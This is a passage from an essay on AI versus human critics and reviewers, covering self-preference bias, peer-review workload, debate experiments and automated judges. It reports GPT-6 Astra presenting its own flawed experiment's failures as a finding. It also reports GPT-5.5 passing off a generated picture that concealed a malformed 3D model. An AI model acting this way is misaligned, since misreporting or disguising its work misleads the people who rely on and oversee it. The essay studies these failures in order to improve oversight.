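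*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such a misunderstanding in an earlier Epoch test. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Every calculation in such a report could be right, so a critic that checked only the calculations would miss the flaw in the experiment.

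More capable models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and sometimes increased it. People can also be biased towards their own work. Trouche and colleagues' participants accepted their own arguments but later rejected the same arguments when they were presented as someone else's. An organization can ask a colleague to check a person's work, but a second copy of a model has the same preferences as the first.

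The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, considered replacing the human judges in its tests of AI on freelance jobs. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that the researchers built to open each piece of work in the appropriate software and inspect it as a client would. They concluded that human judges were still necessary. In one job, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge that looked only at the picture, without inspecting the 3D model, could have accepted the work.

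### What people add, and what it costs

The strongest reason to include a person is that people and models make different errors, so each can catch some of what the other misses. That benefit disappears if the person checks only what the model flags. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites evidence that people may adopt a model's judgment. At ICLR 2024, reviews written with AI assistance gave higher scores, and borderline papers that received such reviews were more likely to be accepted. In a separate benchmark, most of the 12 models rated papers higher than people did, so reviewers may have picked up some of the models' leniency.

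A person may also have a stake in the result. An engineer who will have to maintain a program has a reason to ask whether the design makes sense, even if the code passes every test. Mercier's theory predicts that people with a stake will examine arguments more carefully. The experiments here don't test this, because they don't compare reviewers who would suffer from a mistake with reviewers who wouldn't. A stake can also do harm, since a reviewer whose research competes with a paper has a reason to find fault with it. This is one form of the self-serving conduct that King and Worthington mention.

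Human criticism takes a lot of time. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) counts 125,048 first-round reviews for the 2027 conference. Excluding rebuttals and discussion, these would take about 250,000 hours (125 working years) at two hours each, or about 375,000 hours at three. The number of reviews per paper had nonetheless fallen from 3.90 to 3.09 in a year, and restoring it would take about 33,000 more.

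One proposed response is to give full reviews only to the papers most likely to need them. An automated check would first remove a fifth of submissions for problems with form or basic soundness. Authors would then sort the rest with short judgments, and only the top 30% of all submissions would get three full reviews. At three hours per review, human work would average 4.3 hours per submission, compared with about 9.3 hours for 3.09 full reviews. The saving depends on the early checks not discarding papers that a careful reader would have recognized as good.

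Peer review falls mostly on people with little time to spare. Verma writes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, almost always without pay. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 members. Tired or hurried reviewers are strongly tempted to hand the work to a model, which removes the independent judgment that made them useful.

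A model critic can add to this burden. Li saw an AI-generated review with more than 30 bullet points and worried that authors would have to answer every one. If six of 30 objections matter and each takes ten minutes to check, a person spends five hours on the review, four of them on points that don't matter. CriticGPT's false alarms took up people's time in a similar way. A critic that finds slightly fewer real faults but raises far fewer false ones may therefore be more useful to a human reader.

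The remaining limit is the judge's skill. Carro and colleagues' human judges were wrong about 39% of the time after reading a debate, even though they only had to choose between two short statements. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, so some of the answers they counted as wrong may be disputable. Judging harder work would require more skill, such as the ability to follow a long derivation or notice a missing control in an experiment.

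Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. A judge who is nearly as capable has little to learn, and one who is much weaker may be unable to assess the arguments. Their results for models broadly fit this pattern, but their human judges improved even though the gap between them and the debaters was probably the largest. The experiment didn't vary the gap directly, so it can't show when a task becomes too hard for a person to judge, even with a good critic.
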